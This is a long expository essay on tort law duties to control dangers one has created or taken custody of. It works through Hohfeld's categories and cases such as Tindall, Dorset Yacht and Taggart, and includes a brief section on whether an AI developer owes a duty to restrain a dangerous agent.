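# Legal duties to control dangers one has created or taken custody of

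## What is the difference between being allowed to restrain something and being required to?

Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breaches of contract. The person wronged can sue, usually for money. Most torts are things the wrongdoer did, such as hitting someone or driving carelessly, but courts sometimes also hold people liable for failing to control a danger they created or took into their keeping. The danger may be a fire, an animal or another person. A newer question is whether an advanced AI system could be such a danger, and what its developer would then have to do about it. The older cases are the natural place to start.

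Being required to restrain something and being allowed to are separate legal matters involving different people, even though a duty to restrain might seem to imply permission. Suppose a hospital holds a violent patient on a locked ward, and he has threatened a woman who lives across the road. If the hospital must keep him in, it owes that duty to the woman and to anyone else he is likely to hurt. Whether it may lock him up is a legal question between the hospital and the patient.

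### What the injured person has to prove

A tort claim belongs to the person who suffered the wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* explains that this person starts the case, unlike a criminal prosecution, which the state starts. They have to show only that each part of the claim is more probable than not. The usual remedy is damages, but in a limited range of cases a court will instead grant an injunction, an order to stop the wrongful activity.

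Judges made most of this law case by case, so the rules are scattered across many reported decisions. In the United States, the American Law Institute, a membership body of scholars, judges and practising lawyers, summarises them in Restatements. These are addressed mainly to courts and aim to give the law "as it presently stands or might appropriately be stated by a court" (American Law Institute, 2025). The second half of that phrase allows drafters to improve somewhat on existing law. A Restatement is not itself law, but Open Casebook notes that judges generally treat it as persuasive and sometimes adopt one of its rules into their state's law.

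The most important tort here is negligence, which is careless injury. Suppose the patient gets out and breaks the woman's arm, and she sues the hospital. She must prove duty, breach, causation and injury. Goldberg and Zipursky (2001), in *The Restatement (Third) and the Place of Duty in Negligence Law*, counted every American state, with perhaps two exceptions, as requiring these four elements. They were writing about a draft Restatement that did not treat duty as a separate element and defined the tort as negligent conduct that is a legal cause of physical harm.

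Duty is the hard part of the woman's case. She must show that the hospital owed *her* a duty of care, meaning a duty to take reasonable care to prevent her injury. Tort law contains no general duty to rescue strangers, so it is not enough that the hospital could have protected her. She must also show why it had to, and the usual argument is that it had taken charge of the man who hurt her.

The hospital breaches its duty if it falls short of reasonable care. The Restatement provision reprinted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty* lists the main factors: how likely harm was, how severe it might be, and how burdensome the precautions would have been. A court would ask how probable an attack was, how bad it could foreseeably get, and what a better lock or another night nurse would have cost. The staff's honest best would not be enough if a reasonable person would have done better. In the leading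 case on that point, a farmer had been warned that his hayrick might catch fire by itself. He tried to reduce the risk but increased it, and his neighbour's cottages burned. The court accepted that he had acted to the best of his abilities but held him liable because he had not met the standard of a reasonable person.

To prove causation under the "but for" test, the claimant must show that she would not have been hurt if the hospital had taken reasonable care. If the patient would have broken through any door a reasonable hospital could have fitted, the claimant loses, even if the door the hospital did fit was flimsy. A negligence claim also requires an injury, so a hospital that carelessly leaves the ward unlocked all weekend is not liable if nobody is hurt.

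Under strict liability, a person can be liable without having been careless. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry contrasts drivers, who have a duty not to injure people negligently, with people who blast with dynamite, who have a duty not to injure them "full stop". Someone who blows out a neighbour's windows must pay even if they blasted as carefully as possible. As a hypothetical example, if hospitals were strictly liable for their violent patients, the woman could skip the second step. She would still have to connect her broken arm to the hospital's patient, but the hospital could not defend itself by proving that it ran an exemplary ward.

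### Hohfeld's scheme

Lawyers use the word "right" to mean several different things, and people arguing about restraint are especially likely to shift between these meanings. The standard way to separate them comes from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, whose *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) divides legal positions into a small set of relations, each between two parties. This section uses four of them.

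A *duty* is what one party must do or refrain from doing, and its counterpart is a *claim*. If the hospital has a duty to the woman to keep the patient in, then she has a claim against the hospital that it keep him in. These are one relation seen from its two ends. A *privilege* is the absence of a contrary duty: the hospital has a privilege against the patient to confine him exactly when it owes him no duty not to confine him. Hohfeld needed a name for the patient's end of that relation and, finding none in the language, called it a *no-right*. The patient has no right that the hospital refrain. (Hohfeld had four more terms, for the ability to change legal relations. One of them is "liability", in a sense different from the ordinary one of having to answer in damages.)

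Laid out for the hospital, with "keep him in" as shorthand for taking reasonable care to do so, the possibilities are these:

| The hospital's position | Towards whom | What that person has |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to keep the patient in | The woman | A claim that it keep him in |
| No such duty, hence a privilege to let him go | The woman | No right that it keep him in |
| A privilege to keep the patient in | The patient | No right that it let him go |
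| No such privilege, hence a duty to let him go | The patient | A claim that it let him go |

One of the first two rows must be true, and so must one of the last two. The two choices are independent in this scheme, so all four combinations are possible.

The hospital's position is simplest when it owes the woman a duty of care and has a legal privilege to restrain the patient. But suppose the court order authorising his detention expires at midnight. From then on, holding him may be false imprisonment. The expiry does not by itself cancel the woman's claim, since she was not a party to the order and is in as much danger after midnight as before. A court could avoid the conflict by ruling that reasonable care never requires an unlawful detention. That might well be the right rule, but it would still be a decision about how far the duty extends, and it would need to be justified.

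A hospital may be allowed to restrain a patient without being required to. This happens when a statute lets the hospital hold him for several days, but the courts of that state have decided that hospitals owe no duty to outsiders. If the hospital releases him on the first morning and he walks across the road and breaks a woman's arm, she has no claim against the hospital.

Someone who owes another person a duty to do something will normally also have a privilege, as against that person, to do it. Hohfeld gives the example of a landowner who contracts with a neighbour to enter the landowner's own land, and so has both a duty and a privilege of entering towards that neighbour. Similarly, a hospital with a duty to the woman to confine the patient will normally have a privilege, as against her, to confine him. But she would not object to the confinement anyway. The hospital needs a privilege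 against the patient, and its duty to her does not supply one. How far courts and legislatures have in practice let a custodian's duty bring authority with it is a separate question of positive law.

Each relation therefore needs its own ground. Hohfeld uses self-defence to show how a privilege arises. When one man assaults another, the victim at once gains a privilege to use enough force to repel the attack, because the attacker's conduct has extinguished the victim's duty not to use force against him. That conduct does not also make the victim owe bystanders a duty to fight back.

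Courts had to consider whom a duty was owed to long before Hohfeld clarified the point. In *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an English case of 1842 that Open Casebook's *Duty* reprints, a contractor had promised the Postmaster-General to keep the mail coaches in safe condition. A coach broke down, and its driver was badly hurt. He sued the contractor and lost. One of the judges said that "the fallacy consists in the use of that word 'duty'", because the contractor owed a duty to the Postmaster-General and the driver was trying to sue as if it were owed to him. The judge admitted that the result was harsh. New York's highest court reached the opposite result for car makers in *MacPherson v. Buick Motor Co.* (1916), after a wooden wheel collapsed under a man who had bought his car from a dealer. The court held that a manufacturer who can foresee danger to users from careless work owes them a duty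 of care whatever its contracts provide, so the injured man could bring his own claim without relying on Buick's contract with the dealer.

### What turns on it in practice

The plainest difference is that a privilege need not be used. As far as the patient is concerned, a hospital that may hold him may also release him, for any reason or none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights* calls the freedom either to do a thing or not to do it a full liberty, and contrasts it with the half-liberty of a conscript, who is free to enlist but not to stay at home. A hospital with a duty to the woman is like the conscript, because it is free to hold the patient but not to release him. If it has only the privilege, it may release him to save money or free a bed, and she has no standing to complain.

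If the hospital does owe her a duty, she can enforce it, but negligence requires an injury, so enforcement mostly means damages after her arm is broken. Before then, the pressure on the hospital comes from the prospect of paying those damages. The claim is also hers alone, so a member of the public who is appalled to read about the unlocked ward cannot sue on her behalf.

Legislatures can impose duties that no individual can sue to enforce. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a legal system made up entirely of just and reasonable duties to safeguard others, none of them owed to the people they protected. He thought such a system would be morally deficient even if everyone obeyed, because no one could demand protection as something owed to them. A statute might require hospitals to lock their wards or face a fine, without giving the woman a right to demand that protection.

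Waiver also depends on who holds the claim. In private law the holder can usually release the other party from a duty, within limits and with some exceptions. The woman might release the hospital from its duty to her, but her neighbours would keep their own claims, and neither the hospital nor the patient can waive anything on her behalf. If the patient agrees to stay on the ward, his consent ordinarily gives the hospital a privilege to keep him there without a court order, but the woman cannot consent for him, however frightened she is.

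A privilege to do something also does not oblige other people to let the holder do it. Hohfeld adapted another scholar's example of a man eating a shrimp salad. The owners of the salad tell him that he may eat it if he can, but that they do not promise to leave him alone. He wrongs no one by eating it, but an owner who keeps hold of the dish does not wrong him either. In the same way, a hospital's bare privilege to confine the patient does not oblige his brother to stop helping him out of the window. Hohfeld pointed out that Lord Lindley, an eminent English judge, had wrongly inferred from one person's liberty that everyone else had a duty not to obstruct it. Hohfeld wrote that whether other people should have such a duty is a question of justice and policy that has to be argued on its merits.

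### The same question about an AI agent

The hospital and its patient can be compared to an AI developer, the firm that trains a model, and an AI agent, a system that plans and acts to pursue a goal with little step-by-step human direction. The developer can confine the agent, monitor it, cut off its access, alter it or shut it down. If the agent is dangerous, is the developer required to restrain it or only allowed to? If it is required to, to whom does it owe that duty?

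There is no Restatement on civil liability for AI. The American Law Institute announced a project on the subject in 2024, limited to bodily injury and property damage, but chose to write Principles because there was too little case law to restate. Mark Geistfeld, one of the two law professors in charge of the drafting, gives that reason in The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. The project was still being drafted in June 2026, when the Institute held its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* meeting.

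The law is clearer on the agent's own standing, and treats AI systems as things. They have no legal personality in England and Wales, and nobody can sue or prosecute them, according to the Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), as quoted in Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025). The Commission, an official law-reform body, raised the possibility of changing this for discussion. Several American states have moved to rule out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022 with a provision, reproduced in *Idaho Legislation*, that also denies personhood to nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. Five more states had bills pending at the time of The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticised all of these measures as premature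 and too categorical. A Kentucky legislator proposed another bill in September 2026. It would also stop anyone from using an AI system as a shield against criminal liability, according to James (2026) in *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

According to the text in ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)*, Utah's statute defines legal personhood as having the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of some other legal person. An agent without personhood in that sense has no legal claim against being confined or switched off. The lower half of the hospital's table, where the difficulty was the patient's liberty, is therefore empty for now. The developer does not even need a privilege against the agent, though it may still need one against a customer who has paid for the agent's services. The upper half doesn't change, because a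 developer can wrong no one by shutting down a machine and still not owe anybody a shutdown. A person injured by the agent would have to find the ground for that duty somewhere else.

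## When does creating a danger oblige you to control it?

One possible ground for a developer's duty to control a danger is that the developer created it. Tort law imposes much greater duties on people who create dangers than on people who merely come across them. A man who walks past a stranger drowning in a canal generally has no legal duty to help her, even if there is a rope at his feet, but if he carelessly knocked her in, he is liable for the harm she suffers.

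Judges have long known how bad it looks to let a passer-by ignore a drowning woman. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo*, Justice Kruger (2021) of the Supreme Court of California collected the usual reasons for allowing it. People should be free to decide whether to help a stranger, courts would struggle to say how much unselfishness to require, and it is hard to know whom to blame when fifty people stood on the bank and did nothing. None of these reasons applies to the man who knocked her in. He involved himself in her troubles, the standard he failed to meet is ordinary care, and he is easy to tell apart from the others on the bank.

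### What counts as making things worse

The traditional distinction between acts and omissions is misleading if taken literally. Suppose a driver parks on a hill and forgets the handbrake, and the car rolls into another one. Forgetting the handbrake is an omission, yet nobody doubts that the driver owed a duty of care. *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (Leggatt and Burrows, 2024), a UK Supreme Court judgment, explains this example by considering the whole activity of driving. The car would not have rolled down the hill if the driver had never taken it out, so the driver made matters worse. Kruger took the same approach. A court should ask whether everything the defendant did, taken together, created a risk, rather than look for one decisive act or omission.

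The comparison is therefore with what would have happened if the defendant had done nothing. The results can look odd, because a defendant can act incompetently without being liable. In a 1941 case that Leggatt and Burrows discuss, a very high tide broke a sea wall and flooded some land. The public board with power to repair the wall took 178 days to do a job that should have taken 14. The board was not liable, because the flooding would have lasted at least as long without it. A fire brigade in Hampshire, however, was liable after its officers switched off a sprinkler system and the fire destroyed the building, because this left the owners worse off than if the brigade had never come.

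*Tindall* was a harder case. Before dawn on 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded on black ice into a ditch. He had worked as a road-gritter for ten years and recognised the danger, so he waved at passing traffic and then phoned the police. The officers who came put out a "slow" sign, swept up the debris and asked for a gritter, without making clear that it was urgent. After an ambulance took Kendall away, they picked up their sign and left. About twenty minutes later, another driver lost control on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, and both drivers died.

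Tindall's widow sued the police and lost without a trial. The judges thought the officers had seriously failed in their duty to the public, but they did not owe that duty to Tindall, and they had not created the ice. Her best argument was that the police had made things worse by displacing Kendall, the only person warning drivers. Kendall said he would have kept trying to stop cars if the police had never come.

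The court accepted the principle behind this argument, that someone who puts off or prevents another person's help, and who knows or ought to know it, makes matters worse and owes a duty of care. But the police had no reason to think that Kendall was warning other drivers or meant to. As far as they could tell, he was an injured man who wanted an ambulance.

She also argued that the police had taken control of the scene. This argument failed too, because the police had never taken control of the ice. The ice was some way from the car in the ditch, and one of her complaints was that the police had done nothing about it.

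### Dangers made without fault

The Restatement (Third), the current American summary of tort law, centres on the same distinction. Under section 7, a person ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care when their conduct "creates a risk of physical harm". A court may exempt a whole class of cases, but it must give a reason of principle or policy. Cardi, writing about a draft in *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), called the rule prosaic, because everyone already agreed with it as a general principle, and subtly revolutionary, because the drafters had turned it into a rule that courts could depart from only in unusual cases.

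Under Section 37, a person whose conduct has not created a risk "has no duty of care to the other" unless a listed exception applies. The exceptions include duties that come from a statute, from undertaking to help, or from a special relationship, such as a hospital's with a patient in its custody.

Section 39, also on that list, covers dangers that outlast the conduct that created them. The American Law Institute titled it "Duty Based on Prior Conduct Creating a Risk of Physical Harm". It applies when someone's earlier conduct, "even though not tortious", has created a continuing risk of a kind characteristic of that conduct. That person must then take reasonable care to prevent or limit the harm, even if the earlier conduct was careful and sensible.

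An example in Stapleton's *The Risk Architecture of the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2009) shows why the drafters might have wanted a separate rule. A woman gives her neighbour a tin of food that is dangerously contaminated, though she does not know this and could not reasonably have found out. She learns of it the next week, while the tin is still in the neighbour's cupboard. On one reading of section 7, she met her duty by taking all reasonable care when she handed the tin over, so that section would not now require her to warn the neighbour, but section 39 would.

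The older rule, section 321 of the Restatement (Second) of 1965, differs slightly but leads to much the same result. Under it, the duty begins when a person realises, or should realise, that something they did has created an unreasonable risk. They must then take reasonable care "to prevent the risk from taking effect", even if they had no reason to expect any risk when they acted.

Under section 39, the duty can begin earlier. According to a comment that Stapleton quotes, a person can owe the duty without knowing about the risk, but cannot breach it until the risk is objectively foreseeable. The result for the woman with the tin is the same under either rule. The choice of rule affects whether a judge or jury decides, since judges rule on duty and juries usually rule on breach.

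The standard illustration is *Montgomery v. National Convoy & Trucking Co* (1938), from the Supreme Court of South Carolina. The defendants' trucks stalled on an icy highway and blocked it completely, through no fault of the drivers. According to StudyBuddy Pro, a study guide for law students, the plaintiff's car came over a hill fifteen minutes later and could not stop on the ice. The drivers had had plenty of time to put a warning at the top of the hill, where it would have helped. The jury awarded $3,000, and the court upheld the judgment.

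The drivers had to warn people from a place where a warning would work, but they did not have to move the trucks, which was impossible. If the car had come over the hill thirty seconds after the trucks stalled, it is hard to see what the drivers could have done, and they would probably have won. A farmer watching from a field beside the road, with a lantern and fifteen minutes to spare, would have had no duty to warn the people in the car. The drivers were no more to blame for the ice than he was, but they had a duty because their trucks were blocking the road.

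The same firm had already lost an argument of this kind in North Carolina. In *Love Pender v. The National Convoy and Trucking Company* (1934), a driver trying to turn around got his truck stuck in the soft dirt of a side road, leaving the trailer across the highway near a bend at the bottom of a steep slope. The court held that he had a duty to warn approaching motorists. After *Montgomery*, that duty would not depend on whether he should have picked a better place to turn, although a poor choice might give the injured person a second claim.

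English law seems to take the same position. The police in *Tindall* argued that they had done nothing negligent before Kendall left the scene. Leggatt and Burrows replied that if the police operation as a whole had created a foreseeable danger, failing to take reasonable steps to remove it would have been negligent, even without any earlier negligence.

The criminal law has a well-known parallel in *R v Miller*, which the House of Lords decided in 1983. Miller was squatting in a house and fell asleep on a mattress while holding a lit cigarette. He woke to find the mattress smouldering, moved to another room and went back to sleep. The house caught fire. Falling asleep was not arson, since he had no guilty state of mind then, and lying in the next room looked like a mere omission, but the House of Lords upheld his conviction. Lord Diplock saw no good reason to excuse someone who, with a guilty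 state of mind, fails to take steps within his power against a danger he has created.

*Miller* is narrower than section 39 in that the prosecution had to prove that Miller was reckless, whereas carelessness by the truck drivers was enough in the South Carolina case. Diplock also preferred "responsibility" to "duty", because "duty" suggests something owed to another person, an idea he thought belonged in civil law.

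Nobody in these cases needed permission to deal with the danger. A smouldering mattress has no claim against anyone who pours water on it.

### Dangers that work through other people

A danger can also reach its victim through somebody else's decision. Under section 19 of the Restatement (Third), conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" another person's misconduct. The section concerns breach, so it presupposes a duty. A defendant cannot avoid liability just by pointing out that another person did the actual damage, if that person's misconduct is what made the defendant's conduct risky.

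*Weirum v. RKO General*, a 1975 California case, is the usual example. A Los Angeles radio station with a large teenage audience had a disc jockey drive around the area and offered cash to the first listener to find him. Two teenagers in separate cars chased him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one of them forced another car onto the central divider, killing its driver. The station argued that it had no duty to control its listeners, but the Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict against it. The rule that nobody has to control strangers protects people who fail to step in, and it didn't protect the station because the station had set up the race.

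The station could have met its duty by giving the prize to the tenth caller. It did not have to restrain the teenagers, and it had no authority to pull them over. When a danger arises through other people's actions, the person who created it can often meet their duty by changing their own conduct, so it doesn't matter whether they may restrain anyone. Changing their own conduct is less often enough once the danger is loose and has to be caught.

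A car owner is not usually liable if a thief steals the car and runs someone over. But Kruger discusses an earlier case in which a company left a commercial truck unsecured in a high-crime area, and a thief stole it and injured someone. She explains the company's duty as one of being careful with its own truck. Leaving the truck there increased the risk that someone would misuse it, whereas a defendant who merely fails to protect people from thieves and dangerous drivers has not increased the risk they face.

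*Brown* itself involved such a defendant. Marc Gitelman, a taekwondo coach, sexually abused three teenage athletes while travelling with them to competitions. They sued him, USA Taekwondo and the United States Olympic Committee. USA Taekwondo registered coaches and eventually banned Gitelman, and the Committee oversaw USA Taekwondo. The athletes alleged that abuse by coaches was a known problem, and that the Committee had ordered each sport's governing body to adopt a protection programme and knew USA Taekwondo was late in doing so.

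Their lawyers argued that a court could impose a duty on the Committee simply by weighing the policy factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968). These include how foreseeable the harm was, how blameworthy the defendant was, and how heavy a burden the duty would be. The court rejected this argument. Under the test that Kruger set out, a claimant who cannot show that the defendant created or increased the risk must first identify a special relationship or some other recognised source of a duty to protect. If there is one, the court then considers the policy factors, but only to decide whether to limit the duty.

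The Committee was therefore no longer a defendant. The claim against USA Taekwondo continued because the lower court had found that the organization could control the coach, and the Supreme Court did not review that finding.

The athletes based this part of their case on a failure to protect them. One could also argue that the Committee helped create the risk from bad coaches, because any athlete who wanted to compete had to join USA Taekwondo and train under a coach it had registered. Justice Cuéllar, who agreed with the result, wrote separately that the line between a bystander and a creator of risk can be subtle in principle and hard to apply. He did not accept that the Committee was a bystander. In his view, courts developed the rules about special relationships partly to avoid drawing that line in every difficult case.

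### Is "creating a risk" a good test?

If experienced judges find this line so hard to draw, the phrase "creates a risk" may be relied on too heavily. Stapleton, working from the 2005 draft, thought it was. That draft based its whole account of duty on the phrase without defining it.

An earlier draft said that conduct which causes physical harm necessarily creates a risk of it. Suppose a passer-by leaves a baby to drown in a puddle. The baby would have lived if he had lifted it out, so his inaction passes the "but for" test of causation. If the draft were right, he would therefore have created a risk and owed the baby a duty under section 7. Common-law courts agree almost unanimously that he owes no such duty.

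The drafters removed the statement after criticism. Stapleton complained that the same mistake survived in a note, which suggested asking whether the harm would have happened if the actor had never existed. That complaint seems too harsh. The baby would have drowned even if the passer-by had never existed, so the note's test gives the right answer. The test is also very close to the comparison the UK Supreme Court used in *Tindall*.

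Her own reconstruction is that a person creates a risk by doing something that makes the total risk to others higher than it would otherwise have been. This is clearer but very broad. It covers a doctor who persuades a patient with arthritic knees to take up skiing, and a landlord who lets a house to someone with a vicious dog. It can also be very hard to apply. If someone attacks a customer at a shop that stays open late in a dangerous area, whether the shop created a risk depends on whether the customer would otherwise have stayed at home that night or gone somewhere just as dangerous, and it is not obvious how anyone would find out.

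The Iowa Supreme Court nevertheless adopted the drafters' approach in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). *Close Encounters of the Third Kind*, Steenson's 2023 survey of how the states have responded to the Restatement, describes the case. The owners of a trampoline left it disassembled in their yard. A few weeks later, a thunderstorm blew part of it onto the road, and a driver swerved to avoid it and lost control of his car. The trial judge dismissed the case on the ground that nobody could have foreseen this, and the court of appeals agreed.

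The Supreme Court reversed, holding that foreseeability has no place in deciding whether there is a duty. The owners owed a duty of care unless some principle or policy exempted people like them, and the court found none. If anything, the public interest in keeping trampolines off the road favored a duty. The jury was to consider whether the owners should have foreseen the accident when it decided whether they had been careless.

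Cardi had argued four years earlier for removing foreseeability from duty. He reported that one torts professor tells students that foreseeability might as well be called "strawberry shortcake", because courts have stretched the word so far that it means almost nothing. A judge who rules that there was no duty because the harm was unforeseeable is usually deciding whether the defendant behaved reasonably, which is supposed to be the jury's job. If foreseeability is removed from duty, judges who want to keep a whole class of claims out of court have to say why.

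In *Riedel v. ICI Americas* (2009), a woman sued her husband's employer because he had brought asbestos home on his clothes. Delaware's highest court asked both sides for extra arguments on the Restatement, then declined to adopt any of it. The court was mainly worried that, under section 7, a bar that serves drunk customers would seem to create a risk. Delaware's judges had always left it to the legislature to decide whether bars should pay for the damage those customers do. Steenson found this argument weak because section 7 allows exceptions on grounds of policy, so Delaware could have adopted it and kept its rule about bars. In 2018 the same court overruled *Riedel* on other grounds and held that someone who regularly launders a spouse's asbestos-covered clothes may sue the employer for failing to warn.

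Arizona's objection is more fundamental. In *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018), a majority of its Supreme Court refused to treat creating a risk as a basis for duty. Ernest Quiroz had died in 2014 of mesothelioma, a cancer associated with asbestos. As a boy he had lived with his father, who worked at a plant owned by Reynolds Metal, and his family argued that he had breathed in fibres from his father's work clothes. The majority held that Reynolds had owed him no duty. Arizona had already stopped using foreseeability to decide whether a duty exists, as Steenson explains. A duty there has to come from a recognised special relationship or from public policy, which the court looks for mainly in statutes. Reynolds had no such relationship with its workers' children, and the family had found no statute to support a duty.

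The majority objected that nearly everything people do creates some risk to somebody. If creating risk were enough for a duty, everyone would owe a duty to everyone else all the time, and plaintiffs would no longer have to prove duty separately. Reynolds would have owed a duty to the father's babysitters, waiters, dentist and fellow churchgoers, and to his children's playmates. The majority also thought the line between sections 7 and 37 was an illusion, because a plaintiff can redescribe almost any failure to protect people as conduct that increased the risk to them.

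The two dissenting judges replied that a duty of care would not by itself make Reynolds liable, because the babysitter would still have to prove that Reynolds had been careless and that its carelessness had made her ill. They also denied that they were asking for anything new. They argued that a man who swings a golf club while walking down the pavement owes a duty of care to the people within reach, while a bystander who sees him does not. The majority agreed that the golfer owes a duty, but traced it to the statutes against assault.

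The dissent is more persuasive. It would be strange if the golfer's duty to be careful depended on the legislature's having made it a crime to hit people recklessly. The fear of unlimited claims is more serious, but a court can limit claims and still treat creating a risk as a basis for duty. In *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), which had almost the same facts, the California Supreme Court recognised a duty to prevent workers from carrying asbestos home, but only for the benefit of members of the worker's household. That limit excluded the babysitters and dentists but would have covered a boy in Quiroz's position.

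Cardi predicted that section 7 would change the outcome of negligence cases only at the margins, because judges could still dismiss hopeless claims by ruling that no reasonable jury would find carelessness. That may be true overall, but it was not true for the Quiroz family, who never got to ask a jury whether providing overalls and a changing room would have been too burdensome.

The test is harder to apply to someone who merely possesses a dangerous thing. Stapleton imagines a shopkeeper who carefully puts a gun in a locked box on a high shelf in 2001 and leaves it there for years. Throughout that time, he must owe some duty to people whom a thief might shoot. But Section 7 applies to acts that create a risk, and he has done nothing since 2001 that creates one. Section 39 was meant to help with continuing risks, but Stapleton found it incoherent. She would have rewritten it so that anyone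 in control of a dangerous object owes a duty to manage it carefully and to act if they lose control of it. The law already imposes similar duties on people who control animals or other people. Under her version, the shopkeeper would owe a duty because he controls the gun, regardless of how it came to be on the shelf.

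## When must you control a dangerous person in your charge?

Unlike a gun, a prisoner can act on his own, and courts are reluctant to hold one person liable for what another decides to do. Section 315 of the Restatement (Second) therefore imposes no duty to stop a third person from physically harming others, even on someone who could, unless a special relationship creates one. Cole (1985), in *Lamb v. Hopkins*, quotes the drafters' illustration of a guest in somebody else's car who could prevent an accident with a word to the driver but deliberately says nothing, and is not liable.

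A custodian such as a prison officer has legal power over the prisoner and usually knows his record, while the people who live nearby have no such power, probably know nothing about him and cannot check the locks. *Taggart v. State* (Callow, 1992) quotes a passage in which the Supreme Court of Alaska relied on similar reasons to hold that the state owed a duty of care to the victims of a man on parole, which is early release from prison under supervision. The court reasoned that the state could foresee the danger he posed better than other people could, and that it had substantial power to control him.

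In the leading English case, three officers took a party of young offenders to Brownsea Island in Poole Harbour in September 1962. The offenders came from a Borstal, an institution that held people under 21 for training and reform. The officers had orders to keep them under control, but went to bed instead. Seven of the offenders, five of whom had escaped from Borstals before, took a yacht, ran it into a second yacht, and then boarded and damaged the second. The second yacht's owners sued the Home Office, the government department responsible for the officers.

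In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co Ltd* (1970), the House of Lords had to assume the alleged facts were true, because there had been no trial. It considered only whether the officers could have owed the yacht's owners a duty of care, and a majority held that they could. The Home Office argued that nobody is responsible for the wrongs of an adult who is not his servant or agent. Lord Reid replied that the claim was about the officers' own carelessness. The trainees' decision to steal a boat might have broken the chain of causation if it had been a remote possibility, but it was very likely because they were on an island. Lord Morris based the duty on the officers' right to control the trainees. He added that the owners were suing for a wrong done to them, and that the officers' duty to their employer was a separate matter.

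Viscount Dilhorne dissented. He could find only one English decision, from a county court, in favour of such a duty, and he saw no logical place for it to stop, since a man on the run may steal several cars and break into houses for food many miles away. Lord Diplock accepted the duty but limited it to people whose property was near the place of custody and who were likely to have it taken or damaged by an escaper getting away. Everybody runs some risk from criminals, including those properly released, and he thought only the extra risk to the neighbours justified a claim. His limit is hard on people whose cars are stolen later in the escape, but without a limit the Home Office might have to pay for everything an escaper did until the police caught him.

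### What counts as taking charge

The Restatement (Second) lists the relationships that oblige one person to control another. Section 316 covers parents and their minor children, section 317 covers employers and employees, and section 318 covers people who let others use their land or belongings. Section 319 covers anyone who "takes charge" of another person and knows, or should know, that the person is likely to cause bodily harm unless controlled. Whoever takes charge must use reasonable care to control that person.

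Under Section 41 of the Restatement (Third), someone in a special relationship with a dangerous person owes others reasonable care with regard to the risks that person poses within the scope of the relationship. The section lists parents of dependent children, custodians of people in custody, employers whose work helps an employee to cause the harm, and mental-health professionals with patients, and courts can add others. Because therapists are listed separately from custodians, a plaintiff doesn't have to argue that a therapist has taken charge of a patient who comes in for an hour a week.

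Being related to a dangerous person does not by itself give you a duty to control them. According to the complaint in *Estate of Mathes v. Ireland* (1981), Kenneth Pierce, aged 20, abducted Brenda Mathes from a laundromat at knifepoint and drowned her in a river. Her husband sued Pierce's parents, his grandparents and two psychiatric centres. Judge Garrard, in the Indiana Court of Appeals, upheld the dismissal of the claim against the father, who did not have custody of Pierce and whose only connection with the events was being the father of an adult. Pierce lived with his mother and grandparents, and Garrard allowed the claims against them to continue. The husband would have to prove that they had actually taken charge of Pierce and knew he was likely to hurt somebody, and Garrard thought he was unlikely to succeed.

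Under this rule, a mother who gives her dangerous son a home runs a greater legal risk than a father who stays away. Garrard recognised this problem and quoted a California court that had refused to blame two sisters for taking in their brother, because the law should not discourage people from looking after troubled relatives.

Courts disagree most about offenders who live in the community under supervision. After a Maryland court convicted Russell Newcomer of armed robbery, he served six months in prison and went on probation for the rest of a five-year sentence. He repeatedly drove drunk. In April 1978 a judge warned him that he would probably go to prison if he committed another alcohol offence. A month later he pleaded guilty to one in a different court, but his probation officers did not tell the judge, and they did not report a later conviction for firing a gun. In November 1979 he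 drove drunk again and hit the Lamb family's car, leaving their five-month-old daughter quadriplegic.

Cole, writing for Maryland's highest court, held that the officers owed the family no duty because they had not taken charge of Newcomer. Taking charge typically means having some kind of custody, and Newcomer ran his own daily life. Cole acknowledged that a few courts had found that a defendant took charge of someone without having custody. In one case, the FBI was directing an informant inside the Ku Klux Klan, and he was in the car when Klansmen shot a civil rights activist. The government was still not liable, because the agent in charge had behaved reasonably.

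The Lambs also relied on the probation orders and on a statute requiring the officers to report violations. Cole answered that the officers owed this duty to the court, not to the public. The injured coach driver in *Winterbottom v. Wright* had lost for much the same reason.

In *Taggart*, the Supreme Court of Washington explicitly rejected *Lamb*. One of the parolees, Louie Brock, had a long history of attacking women, usually after drinking. His parole officer saw him once a week, but never tested him for alcohol or drugs and never spoke to his employers or girlfriend. Seven months after his release, Brock assaulted Victoria Taggart, whom he had just met in a bar. The other parolee, Keith Geyman, had disappeared from supervision and gone to Montana, where he was reportedly beating his girlfriend and her children. The Montana police told the Washington authorities that officers were ready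 to arrest him and that they were expecting a warrant. An official failed to pass on the message, and within days Geyman raped the girlfriend's nine-year-old child.

Callow held that parole officers take charge of parolees even without custody or continuous supervision. The state could restrict a parolee's movements, make him report, and forbid him to drink or own a gun, and his officer enforced those conditions. But the court held that officers are immune if they were carrying out a statutory duty and substantially followed their superiors' directions and the relevant guidelines. They do not also have to show that they acted reasonably.

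*Taggart* seems the better decision. Cole was right that probation officers have little control over anyone's daily life, but the officers in *Lamb* did not need much control to report a conviction to a judge who had already said that prison would probably follow. A court can allow for officers' limited powers when it decides what reasonable care required, and it can also ask whether the judge would have sent Newcomer to prison. Maryland's rule ended the Lambs' case before a court could consider either question.

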